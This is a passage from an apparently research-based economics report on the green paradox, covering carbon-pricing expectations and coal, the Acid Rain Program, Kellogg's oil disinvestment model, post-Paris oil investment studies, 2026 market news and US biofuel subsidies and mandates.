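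In Lemoine's working paper, as in one of Gerlagh's models, extraction costs rise with the total already extracted. Lemoine doesn't assume that coal will run out, but an expected carbon price still leads mines to sell more coal before the price takes effect. Some of this coal replaces natural gas, which emits less carbon dioxide. Lemoine estimated that the expected carbon price worked like a subsidy of at least $0.60 for each ton of carbon dioxide from coal.

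The price of natural gas also reacted to the collapse. Lemoine concluded from that reaction that the bill was raising emissions before 2013 but would have reduced total emissions if it had passed. Because the bill failed, no later cap made up for the additional emissions.

The published article attributes the rise in coal prices to storage. An expected carbon price makes stockpiled coal less valuable, which gives its owners a reason to burn or sell it before the policy takes effect. When the bill failed, holding coal became more attractive, and the extra demand for stocks raised coal prices. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, about 0.2 percent of the more than 5 billion tons the United States was emitting each year. Running down a stockpile is a limited form of the green paradox, since it makes emissions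 happen months earlier and stops when the stockpile is gone.

Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico began in the same week, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of Graham's decision. They also question when traders learned of his decision, because the Intrade price had already fallen on the Saturday and Sunday. Their test with coal futures produces an estimate of only −1.02, with a standard error of 1.63. They suggest that air-pollution rules were already restricting American coal, so a climate bill threatened less of its future market.

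### The Acid Rain Program

Researchers can study fuel use directly by looking at an older American law. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed the Acid Rain Program, which capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and causes acid rain. The cap covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units starting in January 1995 and most others starting in 2000, so coal producers had four years' warning.

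Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested three predictions about those four years. Coal would become cheaper as mines hurried to sell it. Power plants would then burn more coal, and especially more high-sulphur coal, because its owners had the most to lose. The researchers used records of coal deliveries to about 400 plants from 1986 to 1994.

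The price of coal for immediate sale did fall, by 9 percent between 1987–1989 and 1990–1992, after adjusting for quality, transport and other factors. The discount on high-sulphur coal grew by about 40 percent once the law was in place. However, the 9 percent figure only compares two periods, with no market unaffected by the law as a control. By 1994, with the cap only months away, coal was more expensive than in 1989. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike in 1993 explains the recovery.

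They could make a better comparison for the amount of coal burned. They compared the plants that faced the 1995 cap with others in the same states that already had to meet federal sulphur limits. The two groups followed similar trends both before and after the law. On average, cheaper coal did not lead the newly regulated plants to burn more of it.

One group of newly regulated plants did respond. These plants bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price instead of signing a long contract, and they bought roughly 14 to 17 percent more coal than the other newly regulated plants. The causation could be reversed, because a plant that needs extra coal will often buy it on the spot market. But the result was similar when the researchers counted only plants that had relied on the spot market every year.

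The prediction about dirtier coal was wrong. From 1991, the newly regulated plants bought cleaner coal on the spot market, even though dirtier coal was more heavily discounted. They seem to have been preparing for the cap. The shift was strongest in states where regulators had to approve each plant's compliance plan.

Power plants had good reasons not to burn more coal. They bought most of it under contracts that averaged about ten years. Many plants already ran close to full capacity, and nobody would enlarge an ageing plant for four years of cheap coal. In their 2014 study, Di Maria and colleagues concluded that market conditions and other regulations had "largely prevented" a green paradox. In *Going Full Circle* (2013), Di Maria and colleagues argue that research on the paradox has mostly neglected this demand side of the market. Schneider, in *Climate policy, resource owners' anticipations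 and the green paradox*, likewise argues that researchers tend to overestimate the damage to climate targets.

The Acid Rain result suggests that a lower oil price doesn't necessarily lead to higher consumption, but it doesn't show that oil consumption would also have stayed the same. Drivers don't buy petrol on ten-year contracts, and countries without climate policies can buy whatever oil becomes cheaper. Di Maria and colleagues also think a green paradox is more likely when only a few countries limit their emissions.

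### News about renewable energy

Both laws would have imposed a binding limit from a known date. Technology-first policy threatens fuel owners less directly, because subsidies and research take away their customers only if the clean alternative becomes good enough. Evidence that traders react to an expected cap therefore doesn't show that they react to expected support for solar panels. Waxman–Markey also included money for clean energy ($200 billion through 2025, according to one news report), but the Intrade contract paid out only for a cap-and-trade system.

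A separate test by Norman and Schlenker comes closer. They compared monthly changes in oil futures with two monthly counts of newspaper articles, one on international climate negotiations and one on renewable-energy policy. The articles ran in ten American newspapers from 1981 to 2019, and Noailly, Nowzohour and van den Heuvel (2021) had sorted them by topic with a computer.

When news about climate negotiations rose by one standard deviation, oil prices fell by about 0.8 percent. The same increase in news about renewable-energy policy had no statistically significant effect, with estimates from +0.20 to +0.33 percent and standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.35.

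They suggest an explanation in which two opposing effects could cancel out. Renewable-energy policy may lower the oil price by leading oil owners to expect a cheaper substitute, as in Hoel's model. But governments have often supported renewables instead of limiting emissions, so news of such support may also lead owners to think a cap is less likely. They would then hold more oil back, which would raise its price.

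In May 2024, Norman and Schlenker had reported a clear rise of 2.6 to 2.7 percent instead. They concluded that oil producers saw renewable-energy policy as "a distraction from climate policy" rather than a threat to their sales. Kellogg also reads an earlier version of the paper as showing that the oil price rises. The May regressions compared months within the same quarter, while the table in the December version lists comparisons within the same year. A result that disappears after such a change is too fragile to support either explanation.

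The December result is also too imprecise to show that renewable-energy policy has no effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. If renewable-energy news lowered oil prices by as much as news about climate negotiations, this test would probably not detect the drop.

The newspaper count is a rough measure of policy. It peaked when American companies accused China of selling solar panels too cheaply, a complaint that could have led to tariffs and more expensive panels. And for most of those four decades, wind and solar competed with coal and gas to generate electricity, while oil mainly fuelled vehicles. Oil owners therefore had little reason to fear better solar panels and more reason to fear biofuel, which replaces petrol directly and which Grafton and colleagues (2014) used to test the effect of subsidies.

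## Oil producers facing electric cars and falling demand

Electric cars, unlike solar panels, take customers directly from oil producers. In Hoel's model, owners who expect a better substitute sell their fuel sooner, and they can do so easily because the model assumes they can extract any amount at any time for free. Real producers have to pay for wells first, so they may decide not to drill if they expect to lose their customers.

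Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, models both responses to find out which is stronger. He assumes that world demand for oil falls to zero over 75 years. The model works the same way whether better technology or stricter policy causes the decline.

### Why wells matter

A company pays for a well before it sells any of the oil. Pumping then costs little, but the well's daily output has a limit, which falls over the years. Kellogg builds on his earlier finding, with Soren Anderson and Stephen Salant, that producers drill more when the oil price rises but don't get more out of existing wells. An owner who wants to sell oil sooner must therefore drill sooner. Drilling faster raises the cost of each well, partly because rigs become more expensive to hire.

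If Q is the rate of oil production, D the new capacity that producers add, and λ the rate at which existing wells decline, then production changes at the rate

Q̇ = D − λQ

The value of one more unit of capacity, θ, is the present value of all the oil it will produce:

θ(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ P(τ) e^(−(r+λ)(τ−t)) dτ

Here P is the oil price and r is the owner's discount rate, the yearly rate at which the owner marks down future income. The decline rate λ has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because a high price in twenty years adds little to the value of a well that will be nearly empty by then.

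Suppose owners had expected oil to sell for $80 a barrel forever and now expect only $40 from the tenth year onwards. At a discount rate of 9 percent, a well whose output declines by 8 percent a year loses about 9 percent of its value, while one whose output declines by 30 percent a year loses only about 1 percent. The loss gives producers a reason to drill fewer long-lived wells and so produce less even before demand has fallen, a response called the disinvestment effect.

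Producers keep drilling until the value of another well just covers its cost, c, plus the scarcity rent, μ, which they give up by using the site now instead of later:

θ = c + μ

Suppose the oil from one more well is worth $50 million and the scarcity rent is $10 million, so the owner will drill any well that costs up to $40 million. If news of falling demand lowers the value of the oil to $45 million and the rent to $2 million, wells costing up to $43 million become worth drilling, and drilling speeds up, as in the green paradox. But if the rent had been only $3 million and fell to zero, the limit would drop from $47 million to $45 million, and drilling would slow down. Falling demand therefore speeds up drilling only when the scarcity rent is large enough to fall by more than the value of the oil.

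### Four kinds of producer

Kellogg divides the world's oil producers into four groups. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) coordinates its members' output, and OPEC+ adds allies such as Russia and Kazakhstan. Core OPEC consists of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which have the cheapest oil. The table shows the main assumptions for each group.

| | Core OPEC | Rest of OPEC+ | Conventional oil elsewhere | Shale oil |
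|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2023 (million barrels a day) | 15.4 | 30.4 | 28.5 | 8.4 |
| Reserves (billion barrels) | 394 | 542 | 563 | 125 |
| Discount rate | 3% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Yearly decline of a well | 8% | 8% | 8% | 30% |
| Oil price at which the cheapest new wells break even | $5 | $10 | $20 | $30 |

The 9 percent discount rate, after inflation, is near the middle of published estimates for private oil companies. Kellogg also applies it to the rest of OPEC+, since most of those countries have poorer credit. Nobody can observe core OPEC's discount rate. Kellogg chose 3 percent because these governments can borrow cheaply. Saudi Arabia, for example, pays only about one percentage point more than the United States.

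This choice has a large effect on the scarcity rent. A profit of $100 40 years from now is worth about $31 today at a 3 percent discount rate, but only about $3 at 9 percent. Patient owners therefore value oil kept for later much more highly. If nobody expects demand to fall, core OPEC's scarcity rent in the model is $30.88 a barrel, while every other group's is less than $4.

Core OPEC also acts as a cartel in the model, holding back some output to keep the price up. The other groups take the price as given. Kellogg sets the remaining drilling costs so that the model reproduces each group's actual output in 2023, when oil cost about $82 a barrel.

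### Comparing producers who foresee the decline with producers who do not

Falling demand reduces extraction even if it takes everyone by surprise. To isolate the effect of foresight, Kellogg runs the model twice with the same decline. In one run, producers know the whole path of demand from the start. In the other, they learn every six months that demand has fallen and plan their drilling as if it won't fall any further.

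If demand never falls, producers eventually extract all 1,624 billion barrels of reserves. If demand falls unexpectedly, they extract 1,244 billion. If they foresee the decline, they extract 1,185 billion, which is 27.1 percent less than with no decline and 4.8 percent less than with an unexpected one. The difference between the last two cases is 59 billion barrels, about two years of output at the 2023 rate. The disinvestment effect is therefore stronger than the green paradox in this version of the model.

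In the first six months, producers who foresee falling demand drill 2 percent less than they would if they expected steady demand, even though customers still want as much oil as before.

Foresight of falling demand reduces output most among conventional producers outside core OPEC, who have long-lived wells and little scarcity rent to lose. It barely changes output among shale producers, who also have little rent to lose but recover their investment within a few years.

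Core OPEC extracts more oil when it foresees the decline in demand than when it doesn't. Its scarcity rent falls from $30.88 to zero, so it gains much less by keeping oil for later. Other producers are also drilling less, which leaves more of the market to core OPEC. Sinn's argument therefore fits the three countries with the cheapest oil, but their extra output doesn't make up for the cuts elsewhere.

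### When foresight raises extraction

Kellogg repeated the comparison under many other assumptions. The table shows, for some of these versions, how much total extraction differs when producers foresee the decline in demand rather than being surprised by it.

| Version of the model | Effect of foresight |
|---|---|
| Main version | −4.8% |
| All wells decline by 30 percent a year | −1.4% |
| Investments pay off at once | +2.3% |
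| All producers discount at 9 percent | −6.8% |
| All producers discount at 3 percent | +3.5% |
| Investments pay off at once and all producers discount at 3 percent | +11.0% |
| Reserves of 1,283 billion barrels | +4.6% |
| Reserves of 2,602 billion barrels | −7.9% |
| Demand reaches zero in 50 years | −8.5% |
| Demand reaches zero in 100 years | +0.1% |

If investments pay off immediately, there is no disinvestment effect, and the model works much like Sinn's. Foresight then raises extraction by only 2.3 percent, because most producers have little scarcity rent to lose. The increase reaches 11.0 percent if every producer also discounts at 3 percent, which gives them all rents of more than $20 a barrel.

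Kellogg considers both conditions unlikely and concludes that the green paradox is probably not a significant problem for policies or technologies that reduce future oil demand. But the direction of the effect is less certain than his conclusion suggests. With reserves about a fifth smaller than in the main version, foresight raises extraction by 4.6 percent, even though wells last just as long. Kellogg defends his main estimate of reserves as already cautious. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and the American government both publish higher figures.

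Even when foresight raises extraction, the decline in demand lowers it overall. In the version with the 11.0 percent increase, producers extract 1,093 billion barrels if the decline surprises them and 1,214 billion if they foresee it, both well below the 1,624 billion they extract without the decline. The present value of extraction, which Kellogg uses as a rough proxy for climate damage, is also lower with the decline in every version he reports, so none of them suggests a strong green paradox.

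This reassuring result depends partly on the kind of decline he studies, in which demand starts shrinking immediately and, in nearly every version, eventually disappears. In the first illustration of Hoel's model, by contrast, the improved substitute took no customers for 38 years.

Kellogg also tests a decline in demand that starts five years later, as it might after a government announces a future policy. Producers at first drill more than they would without the decline, because new wells will have produced much of their oil before demand falls. Oil becomes cheaper, as it did in Norman and Schlenker's futures data. But the disinvestment effect grows as the decline approaches, and over the whole period foresight lowers extraction by 3.5 percent. A weak green paradox can therefore occur in the first few years even when foresight leads producers to leave more oil in the ground.

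If core OPEC also discounts at 9 percent, the same five-year delay leads producers to drill less from the start. Oil then costs $84.50 a barrel at the start of the fifth year, compared with $83.18 if nobody expects a decline. In a 2023 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey cited by Kellogg, most oil and gas executives also thought that a move away from fossil fuels would raise the oil price over five years.

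An expected decline in demand could also break up the cartel. Its members hold back output today to earn higher profits later, so they have less reason to cooperate if they expect those profits to shrink. When Kellogg lets core OPEC start competing for this reason, anticipating the decline lowers extraction by 2.3 percent instead of 4.8 percent.

The model leaves out exploration and large projects such as deepwater platforms. These take years to produce any oil, so including them would strengthen the disinvestment effect. The model also leaves out coal, which emits more carbon dioxide than oil and doesn't come from wells that decline in this way, so the results can't show whether coal owners would sell sooner.

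### What oil companies did after the Paris Agreement

After governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, many of them announced targets for cutting emissions. Two groups of economists have studied how oil companies responded, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both used computer counts of how often two-word phrases about climate change appeared in transcripts of each company's calls with financial analysts, in which managers discuss the company's results.

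*The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policy reduced investment. The three International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists studied up to 117 listed oil and gas companies from 2012 to 2019. Their first, simple comparison adjusted for the current oil price and for differences between companies. It showed that after 2015, investment by these companies was 22.6 percent lower relative to companies outside the energy industry.

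They treat this figure as an upper limit because the agreement came during a slump in the oil market. The price had roughly halved as American shale output boomed, and companies may have expected it to stay low for years, which would have discouraged drilling regardless of climate policy.

Their preferred estimate uses differences between individual companies. They test whether an oil company invests less in years when its calls contain more phrases such as "carbon tax", after removing anything that affects the whole oil industry in a given year. A typical increase in such phrases (one standard deviation) goes with a 3 percent fall in investment. They then apply this estimate to each company's increase between 2015 and 2019 and add up the results, finding that climate policy reduced the industry's investment by 6.5 percent, with the largest effect in Europe.

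*Burn now or never?*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues, compares fossil fuel companies only with each other. It splits 103 companies in half by how often climate change came up in their calls between 2010 and 2015. If the agreement made companies fear for future sales, the half that talked more about climate change should have reacted more strongly.

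After the agreement, this group's investment rose by about 30 percent relative to the other group's. The additional spending went mainly into extracting fossil fuels. The effect was about twice as large in Europe, where companies had more reason to expect strict policies, although the difference between the continents was not statistically significant. Adolfsen and colleagues take these results as support for the green paradox.

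However, both groups cut their investment after 2015. In one version of the regression, investment relative to the value of existing equipment fell by about half in the group that talked less about the climate and by about a third in the group that talked more. The 30 percent figure therefore reflects a smaller cut, which is weaker evidence for the green paradox than an increase would be.

Adolfsen and colleagues blame the general fall on cheap oil. They argue that if the agreement had caused it, the companies most exposed to climate policy would have cut the most. But their method compares more exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it can't detect an effect that was the same for both. If the agreement led every oil company to drill 10 percent less, the comparison would not change.

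The companies that talked more about the climate were also about four times as large, and their share prices depended less on the price of oil, so they may simply have coped better with the slump. Adolfsen and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and the result held. They also found a smaller but significant effect when they repeated the test as if the Paris Agreement had come in 2012, 2013 or 2014. Some effect is expected, because the years after each false date include the years after the real one, but the timing still does not clearly point to the agreement as the cause.

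### What could reconcile the two studies

Adolfsen and colleagues object that companies outside the energy industry are a poor comparison, because cheap oil helped them while it hurt oil producers. This is a good objection to the 22.6 percent figure but a much weaker one to the 6.5 percent figure, which relies on differences within the oil industry.

The studies also measure exposure differently. The IMF economists counted only talk about climate policy and followed it from year to year. The ECB paper counted all talk about climate change, including business opportunities, and fixed each company's group before the agreement. It could therefore count a large company that had long discussed the climate as exposed, even if the threat from new policies barely changed after 2015. The ECB sample also includes coal miners and refiners.

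Both findings could also be partly right. With a delayed decline in demand, Kellogg's model produces more drilling at first if core OPEC discounts at 3 percent, and less if it discounts at 9 percent. Adolfsen and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Nico Bauer and others that used two large models of the world's energy system. The disinvestment effect was usually stronger than the green paradox, but the green paradox became more important when policies were weak or more than ten years away.

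Both studies use listed companies, so they leave out the producers most likely to sell early, the core OPEC countries, where state-owned companies make the major decisions. The IMF sample contained only two companies from the Middle East and North Africa. A fall in investment among listed companies is consistent with Kellogg's model, but it can't show whether Saudi Arabia or Kuwait did the opposite.

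*Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms* (Le Lann, 2026) separates the effects of clean energy support from those of policies that restrict or tax fossil fuels. It found that companies with oil and gas fields in their own country increased their long-run investment in extraction when that country strengthened its renewable energy subsidies, which Le Lann attributes to incomplete carbon pricing. European companies with domestic fields made lasting cuts to this investment when their governments strengthened plans to phase out fossil fuel heating. Stricter carbon pricing also reduced investment by international companies based in Europe and North America, but only briefly.

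Le Lann's result for subsidies is closer to a test of technology-first policy than either study of the Paris Agreement, and it points towards the green paradox. But it concerns spending on extraction, and more spending in one country doesn't necessarily raise world output. Kellogg's model includes how competing producers respond, which a study of individual companies can easily miss.

### Investment and output in 2025 and 2026

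The IEA expects investment in oil to fall for the third year in a row in 2026, to below $500 billion (Oil Review Middle East, *Oil investment declines while gas investment rises*, 2026). The longer-term fall is much larger. Beer (2025), in *‘Say vs. Do Chasm’ Shows Fossil Industry Facing Rapid Decline, Crumbling Demand*, reported that the oil and gas industry was investing $500 to $600 billion a year, about 40 percent below its peak of nearly $900 billion more than a decade earlier.

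In *The quiet retreat*, the British think tank Carbon Tracker interprets the fall in spending as disinvestment. It argues that companies are relying on their existing fields because they know that electric cars are taking their market. The fall is consistent with this explanation, but spending could also have fallen because investment was unusually high during the shale boom and the oil price then collapsed.

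The latest fall is more surprising because oil has been expensive. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war has disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Since then the price of a barrel has moved between $72 and $114, and was $90.84 in late November, according to Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

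The IEA attributes low spending on oil to uncertainty about how long prices will stay high, the years it takes to develop new projects, and the difficulty of getting rigs and equipment. The first two reasons resemble Kellogg's argument, since a company won't pay for a long-lived well if it expects a lower price later. But here companies fear that prices will fall when the war ends, which has little to do with electric cars.

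Zawya's *Natural gas spending to hit 10 year high in 2026* (2026) reported that the IEA expects investment in gas projects to rise by more than 10 percent to $330 billion, the most in ten years. Electric cars threaten oil much more than gas, so this pattern fits the disinvestment effect. The war could also have caused it, because countries that lost gas from the Middle East are looking for it elsewhere.

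Lower investment can reduce output quickly. IEA director Fatih Birol said in Journal of Petroleum Technology's *IEA upstream spending must remain high to offset faster decline rates* that nearly 90 percent of spending on oil and gas production only replaces what existing fields lose each year. If all spending stopped, the world would lose about 5.5 million barrels a day of oil output every year, up from 3.9 million in 2010. Part of the increase in annual losses comes from shale wells, which decline quickly. In Kellogg's model, a larger share of such wells also weakens the disinvestment effect, because their owners don't need to look far ahead.

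OPEC's recent decisions are weak evidence of how its members view electric cars. Seven OPEC+ countries, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, last agreed to raise output in August 2026 and have kept their targets unchanged since September. At their 29 November meeting, they warned about attacks on energy infrastructure and disclosed no targets for 2027. The targets matter less than usual because the war has left most Gulf members pumping well below them (The Straits Times, *OPEC+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call*, 2026). Even if core OPEC members wanted to bring oil sales forward in 2026, they could not easily do so.

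Some members want to produce more. Iraq's oil minister said in November that his country was negotiating for a higher ceiling. OPEC plans to set each country's 2027 production baseline by assessing how much it can sustainably produce, according to EconoTimes' *Seven OPEC+ Producers End Meeting Without Disclosing 2027 Oil Targets* (2026). A country that drills more wells could therefore gain a larger quota, which gives it a reason to invest even if it expects no change in demand.

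## Biofuel subsidies in the United States

Ethanol, an alcohol that American companies make mostly from corn, has competed with petrol for decades, while electric cars have only recently begun to take customers from oil producers. It is also the main case in which economists have tested the effect of a clean-fuel subsidy, rather than that of an expected cap or a general fall in demand.

The federal government supports biofuel through subsidies, such as tax credits, that make it cheaper to produce or sell, and through the Renewable Fuel Standard, which forces fuel companies to buy it. Koplow (2009), in *State and federal subsidies to biofuels*, counted hundreds of subsidies, which at the time were together worth half or more of the retail price of ethanol and biodiesel.

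Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and expanded it in 2007 (Congressional Research Service, *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, 2025). The law required 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, rising to 36 billion in 2022. Each gallon earns one tradable credit, or more if it contains more energy than ethanol. Refiners and importers must hand in enough credits each year to cover a set percentage of the petrol and diesel they sell. A company that blends too little biofuel has to buy credits from one that blends more.

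Since 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has set the required amounts. In March 2026 it set the highest requirements so far, 26.81 billion credits for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027. Most of the growth is in substitutes for diesel. According to Lafferty, Kriha and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight, the EPA expects the country to produce and use 60 percent more biodiesel and renewable diesel than in 2025. Producers can also claim a newer tax credit, although the Treasury had not issued final rules for it as of spring 2026, according to Crux's *What final 2026–2027 RFS volumes mean for RNG, renewable diesel, SAF*.

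Exemptions for small refineries loosen the requirement in practice. In August 2026 the EPA exempted 29 of them from all or part of their 2025 obligations, waiving 1.76 billion credits rather than the 990 million it had expected (EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan* (2026)). It has proposed making other companies cover the difference in 2026 and 2027, but had not made a final decision by 4 December.

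The standard requires a minimum amount of biofuel but does not cap oil use, so it is a technology-first policy. Its effect on emissions depends on how much oil each gallon of biofuel replaces.

### Why a gallon of ethanol replaces less than a gallon of petrol

When ethanol enters the market, demand for oil falls and so does its price. Drivers at home and abroad then burn more fuel, which cancels part of the reduction in oil use. This is a form of leakage, and it happens even if oil producers don't take the future into account.

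The numbers in this example are invented, and each unit contains the same amount of energy. The world burns 400 units of petrol at $3 each, of which Americans burn 100. For every 10 cents the price falls, Americans use 1 more unit of fuel, drivers elsewhere use 3 more, and oil companies supply 4 fewer. The American government wants to add 8 units of ethanol, which cost $5 each to make.

The government could pay a subsidy that lets ethanol sell at the same price as petrol. If this added 8 units of ethanol, the market would have 8 units too many at $3. The price would fall to $2.90, where drivers use 4 more units of fuel and oil companies supply 4 fewer units of petrol. The 8 units of ethanol would therefore replace only 4 units of petrol, a displacement of 0.5 units of petrol per unit of ethanol.

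A mandate puts the cost on drivers instead of taxpayers. Fuel companies must buy the 8 units at full cost, and they recover the money by charging more at American pumps.

| | No support | Subsidy | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World price of petrol | $3.00 | $2.90 | $2.88 |
| American pump price | $3.00 | $2.90 | $3.05 |
| Fuel used in America, including ethanol | 100 | 101 | 99.5 |
| Petrol burned elsewhere | 300 | 303 | 303.6 |
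| Petrol burned worldwide | 400 | 396 | 395.1 |

Under the mandate, Americans use slightly less fuel than before because they pay more for it. Drivers elsewhere pay nothing for the ethanol but still benefit from cheaper petrol, so they burn more. Displacement rises to about 0.61. But a mandate doesn't always raise the pump price. If ethanol cost $4 a unit, the fall in the price of petrol would outweigh the cost of the ethanol, and Americans would pay about $2.98.

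A subsidy can also weaken a mandate. If the government required the 8 units and then paid $2.10 towards each, the pump price would drop back to $2.90. Fuel companies would buy no more ethanol than the mandate required, but the world would burn almost one more unit of petrol. The United States has often used both policies at once.

A fall in one country's oil use can overstate the fall in world use. In the example, the subsidy cuts American petrol use by 7 units but world use by only 4. In its *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026), the EPA says its new rule will reduce dependence on foreign oil by roughly 300,000 barrels a day. Some of the oil that Americans no longer import could go to other buyers.

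### Emissions from the ethanol itself

Ethanol also causes emissions of its own. Farmers use fertiliser and diesel, and distilleries burn fuel. Let s be the share by which a unit of ethanol emits less than a unit of petrol, and d the displacement. Each unit of ethanol then changes total emissions, measured in units of petrol, by

(1 − s) − d

Suppose ethanol emits 20 percent less than petrol. If each unit of ethanol displaces 0.5 units of petrol, it adds 0.8 units of emissions and removes 0.5, so total emissions rise. They would fall only if ethanol emitted more than 50 percent less than petrol under the subsidy, or more than about 39 percent less under the mandate.

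Growing corn for ethanol on land that used to produce food can also release carbon, because someone may plough up grassland or clear forest elsewhere to replace the food. This lowers s but has no direct effect on d. The EPA compared five models in 2023 and found that their estimates of land-use change varied significantly, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Better biofuel would solve the land-use problem but not the price problem. A fuel made from waste might need no new land and emit 80 percent less than petrol. If each unit replaced a full unit of petrol, it would cut emissions by 80 percent of what a unit of petrol emits. If it replaced only half a unit, the cut would be 30 percent.

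In *The Green Paradox of U.S. Biofuel Subsidies*, Allaire and Brown (2015) simulated American energy markets to estimate the combined result for 2005 to 2009. They found that ethanol subsidies raised greenhouse gas emissions. Ethanol emitted less than petrol over its life cycle, but the subsidies made blended fuel cheaper, and people used enough additional fuel to outweigh that advantage. Biodiesel subsidies had an ambiguous effect, so the ethanol result is weak evidence about the effect of the growth in diesel substitutes that the EPA now plans.

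Allaire and Brown call their result a green paradox, but it comes from drivers responding to a lower price, not from oil owners selling early. The result comes from a simulation, so it depends on assumptions about how strongly drivers and producers respond to prices.

### Whether subsidies sped up American oil production

In the example, oil companies always supply less once ethanol arrives. If they supplied more, lower prices alone could not explain it, but early selling might. In theory, a subsidy can speed up extraction or slow it down. Grafton, Kompas and Long (2012), in *Substitution between biofuels and fossil fuels*, showed that the outcome depends on the shapes of the demand curve for energy and the supply curve for biofuel.

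Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2014), in *US biofuels subsidies and CO2 emissions*, then tested the effect with data from 1981 to 2011. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Paradox of Subsidy* (2014), their regression explains each year's American oil production by current energy prices and the previous year's oil price, oil production and biofuel production. They left out 2010 and 2011 oil production from the Bakken and Eagle Ford shale regions.

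The researchers had no single measure of the subsidies, which governments paid at many stages of production. They used biofuel output as a proxy, arguing that the two were almost perfectly correlated.

Grafton and colleagues found that when biofuel output rose by 1 percent, American companies extracted 0.04 percent more oil the next year and 0.09 percent more in the long run. They regard this as a weak green paradox.

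Their case for a strong paradox depends on how much less biofuel emits than fossil fuel. They calculate that biofuel raised emissions in the short run if its emissions were less than 26 percent lower than fossil fuel's, and in the long run if they were less than 57 percent lower. These thresholds correspond to displacements of 0.74 and 0.43 in the formula above, which imply that each unit of biofuel led American companies to extract about a quarter of a unit of additional oil at first and more than half a unit eventually.

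Whether ethanol passed these thresholds depends on which estimate of its emissions saving is right. Grafton cites a saving of about 13 percent, including land use, which is well below both thresholds. Other studies estimate a saving of between 20 and 60 percent, so ethanol might have passed the lower threshold and possibly the higher one.

The calculation assumes that biofuel otherwise replaces fossil fuel one for one, which ignores the extra fuel drivers burn when prices fall. It also counts only American oil. If foreign producers cut back when American companies extracted more, world emissions would have risen by less.

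Grafton and colleagues also use "strong" differently from Gerlagh, since they ask only whether carbon dioxide emissions rose during the period. Grafton told Canary Media, in *Do U.S. biofuel subsidies speed up oil production?*, that companies don't necessarily extract more oil over time. He called the evidence "a slam dunk" but the effect "not large in the grand scheme of things".

The study's evidence that biofuel subsidies increase oil output is not conclusive. Norman and Schlenker point out that it uses yearly biofuel output to represent subsidies, and that governments may find it easier to introduce a subsidy when demand for fuel is high. High demand would also encourage ethanol plants to produce more and oil companies to drill more, so biofuel and oil output could rise together even if no oil company responded to the subsidies. Including energy prices in the regression removes some of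 this effect but probably not all of it, and using the previous year's biofuel output helps little if high demand lasts for several years.

The study also has only about 30 yearly observations. American companies are unlikely to sell early, because they earn little scarcity rent in Kellogg's model.

### Announcing a mandate years in advance

Congress announced the 36-billion-gallon target 15 years before it was due, which gave oil producers time to sell early and biofuel producers time to build capacity. *Biofuel Mandating and the Green Paradox* (Okullo, Reynès and Hofkes, 2016) models both responses.

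In one version, biofuel producers respond only to current prices. Oil producers sell early, which lowers the price of fuel, so biofuel output is lower than it would have been without the announcement. Okullo and colleagues call this a double green paradox.

In this version, postponing the mandate slows extraction. Oil producers have more years to sell before the mandate begins, so they extract less each year, although they extract more in total over that period.

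In the other version, biofuel producers also look ahead. Building capacity quickly costs more than building it gradually, so they start before the mandate requires it. Their additional fuel competes with oil before the mandate takes effect. Oil production in that period may rise or fall, depending mainly on how heavily producers discount future income and partly on how much oil is left. In this version, postponing the mandate can increase early oil sales, because it also gives biofuel producers less reason to build soon.

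Okullo and colleagues then simulated mandates in a model of the world oil market with 18 oil-producing and four biofuel-producing regions. The mandates apply in the rich countries of the OECD, and producers learn of them in 2015. The table shows the change in world oil production from 2015 to 2019 under two plans. One requires a 20 percent biofuel share from 2035. The other requires 10 percent from 2025, 20 percent from 2035 and 40 percent from 2045.

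| Version of the model | 20 percent from 2035 | Rising to 40 percent by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version (everyone discounts at 5 percent) | −0.27% | −0.27% |
| Oil producers discount at 1.5 percent | −0.04% | +0.51% |
| Biofuel producers discount at 10 percent | +0.03% | −0.07% |
| Smaller oil reserves | −0.10% | −0.07% |

In the main version, biofuel producers add about 0.6 million barrels a day over the first decade, and oil producers cut about 0.4 million. Each barrel of biofuel therefore replaces about two-thirds of a barrel of oil, even before any mandate takes effect.

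Early selling becomes the stronger response if oil producers are very patient and expect a strict mandate later. It can also be barely stronger if biofuel producers demand a high return and the mandate starts late. Okullo and colleagues conclude that governments should start mandates early, even with small targets, instead of announcing ambitious ones for the distant future.

The effect also depends on the type of mandate. A required share works partly like a tax on oil, while a required volume only adds biofuel, so a share threatens oil producers more. With patient oil producers and the stricter plan, production rises by 0.51 percent under a required share but by only 0.02 percent under the equivalent volume. American law sets a volume, which the EPA converts into percentages.

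These results depend on biofuel producers believing the announcement, and American producers had reason to doubt it. The EPA lowered the total requirement every year from 2014 to 2022, mainly because companies made too little advanced biofuel, a category that must emit at least 50 percent less than the fuel it replaces. For 2022, the agency required 20.63 billion gallons instead of 36 billion, according to its *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026). A company that had built plants for the original target could have lost a lot of money. Oil producers who doubted the target would also have had less reason to sell early.

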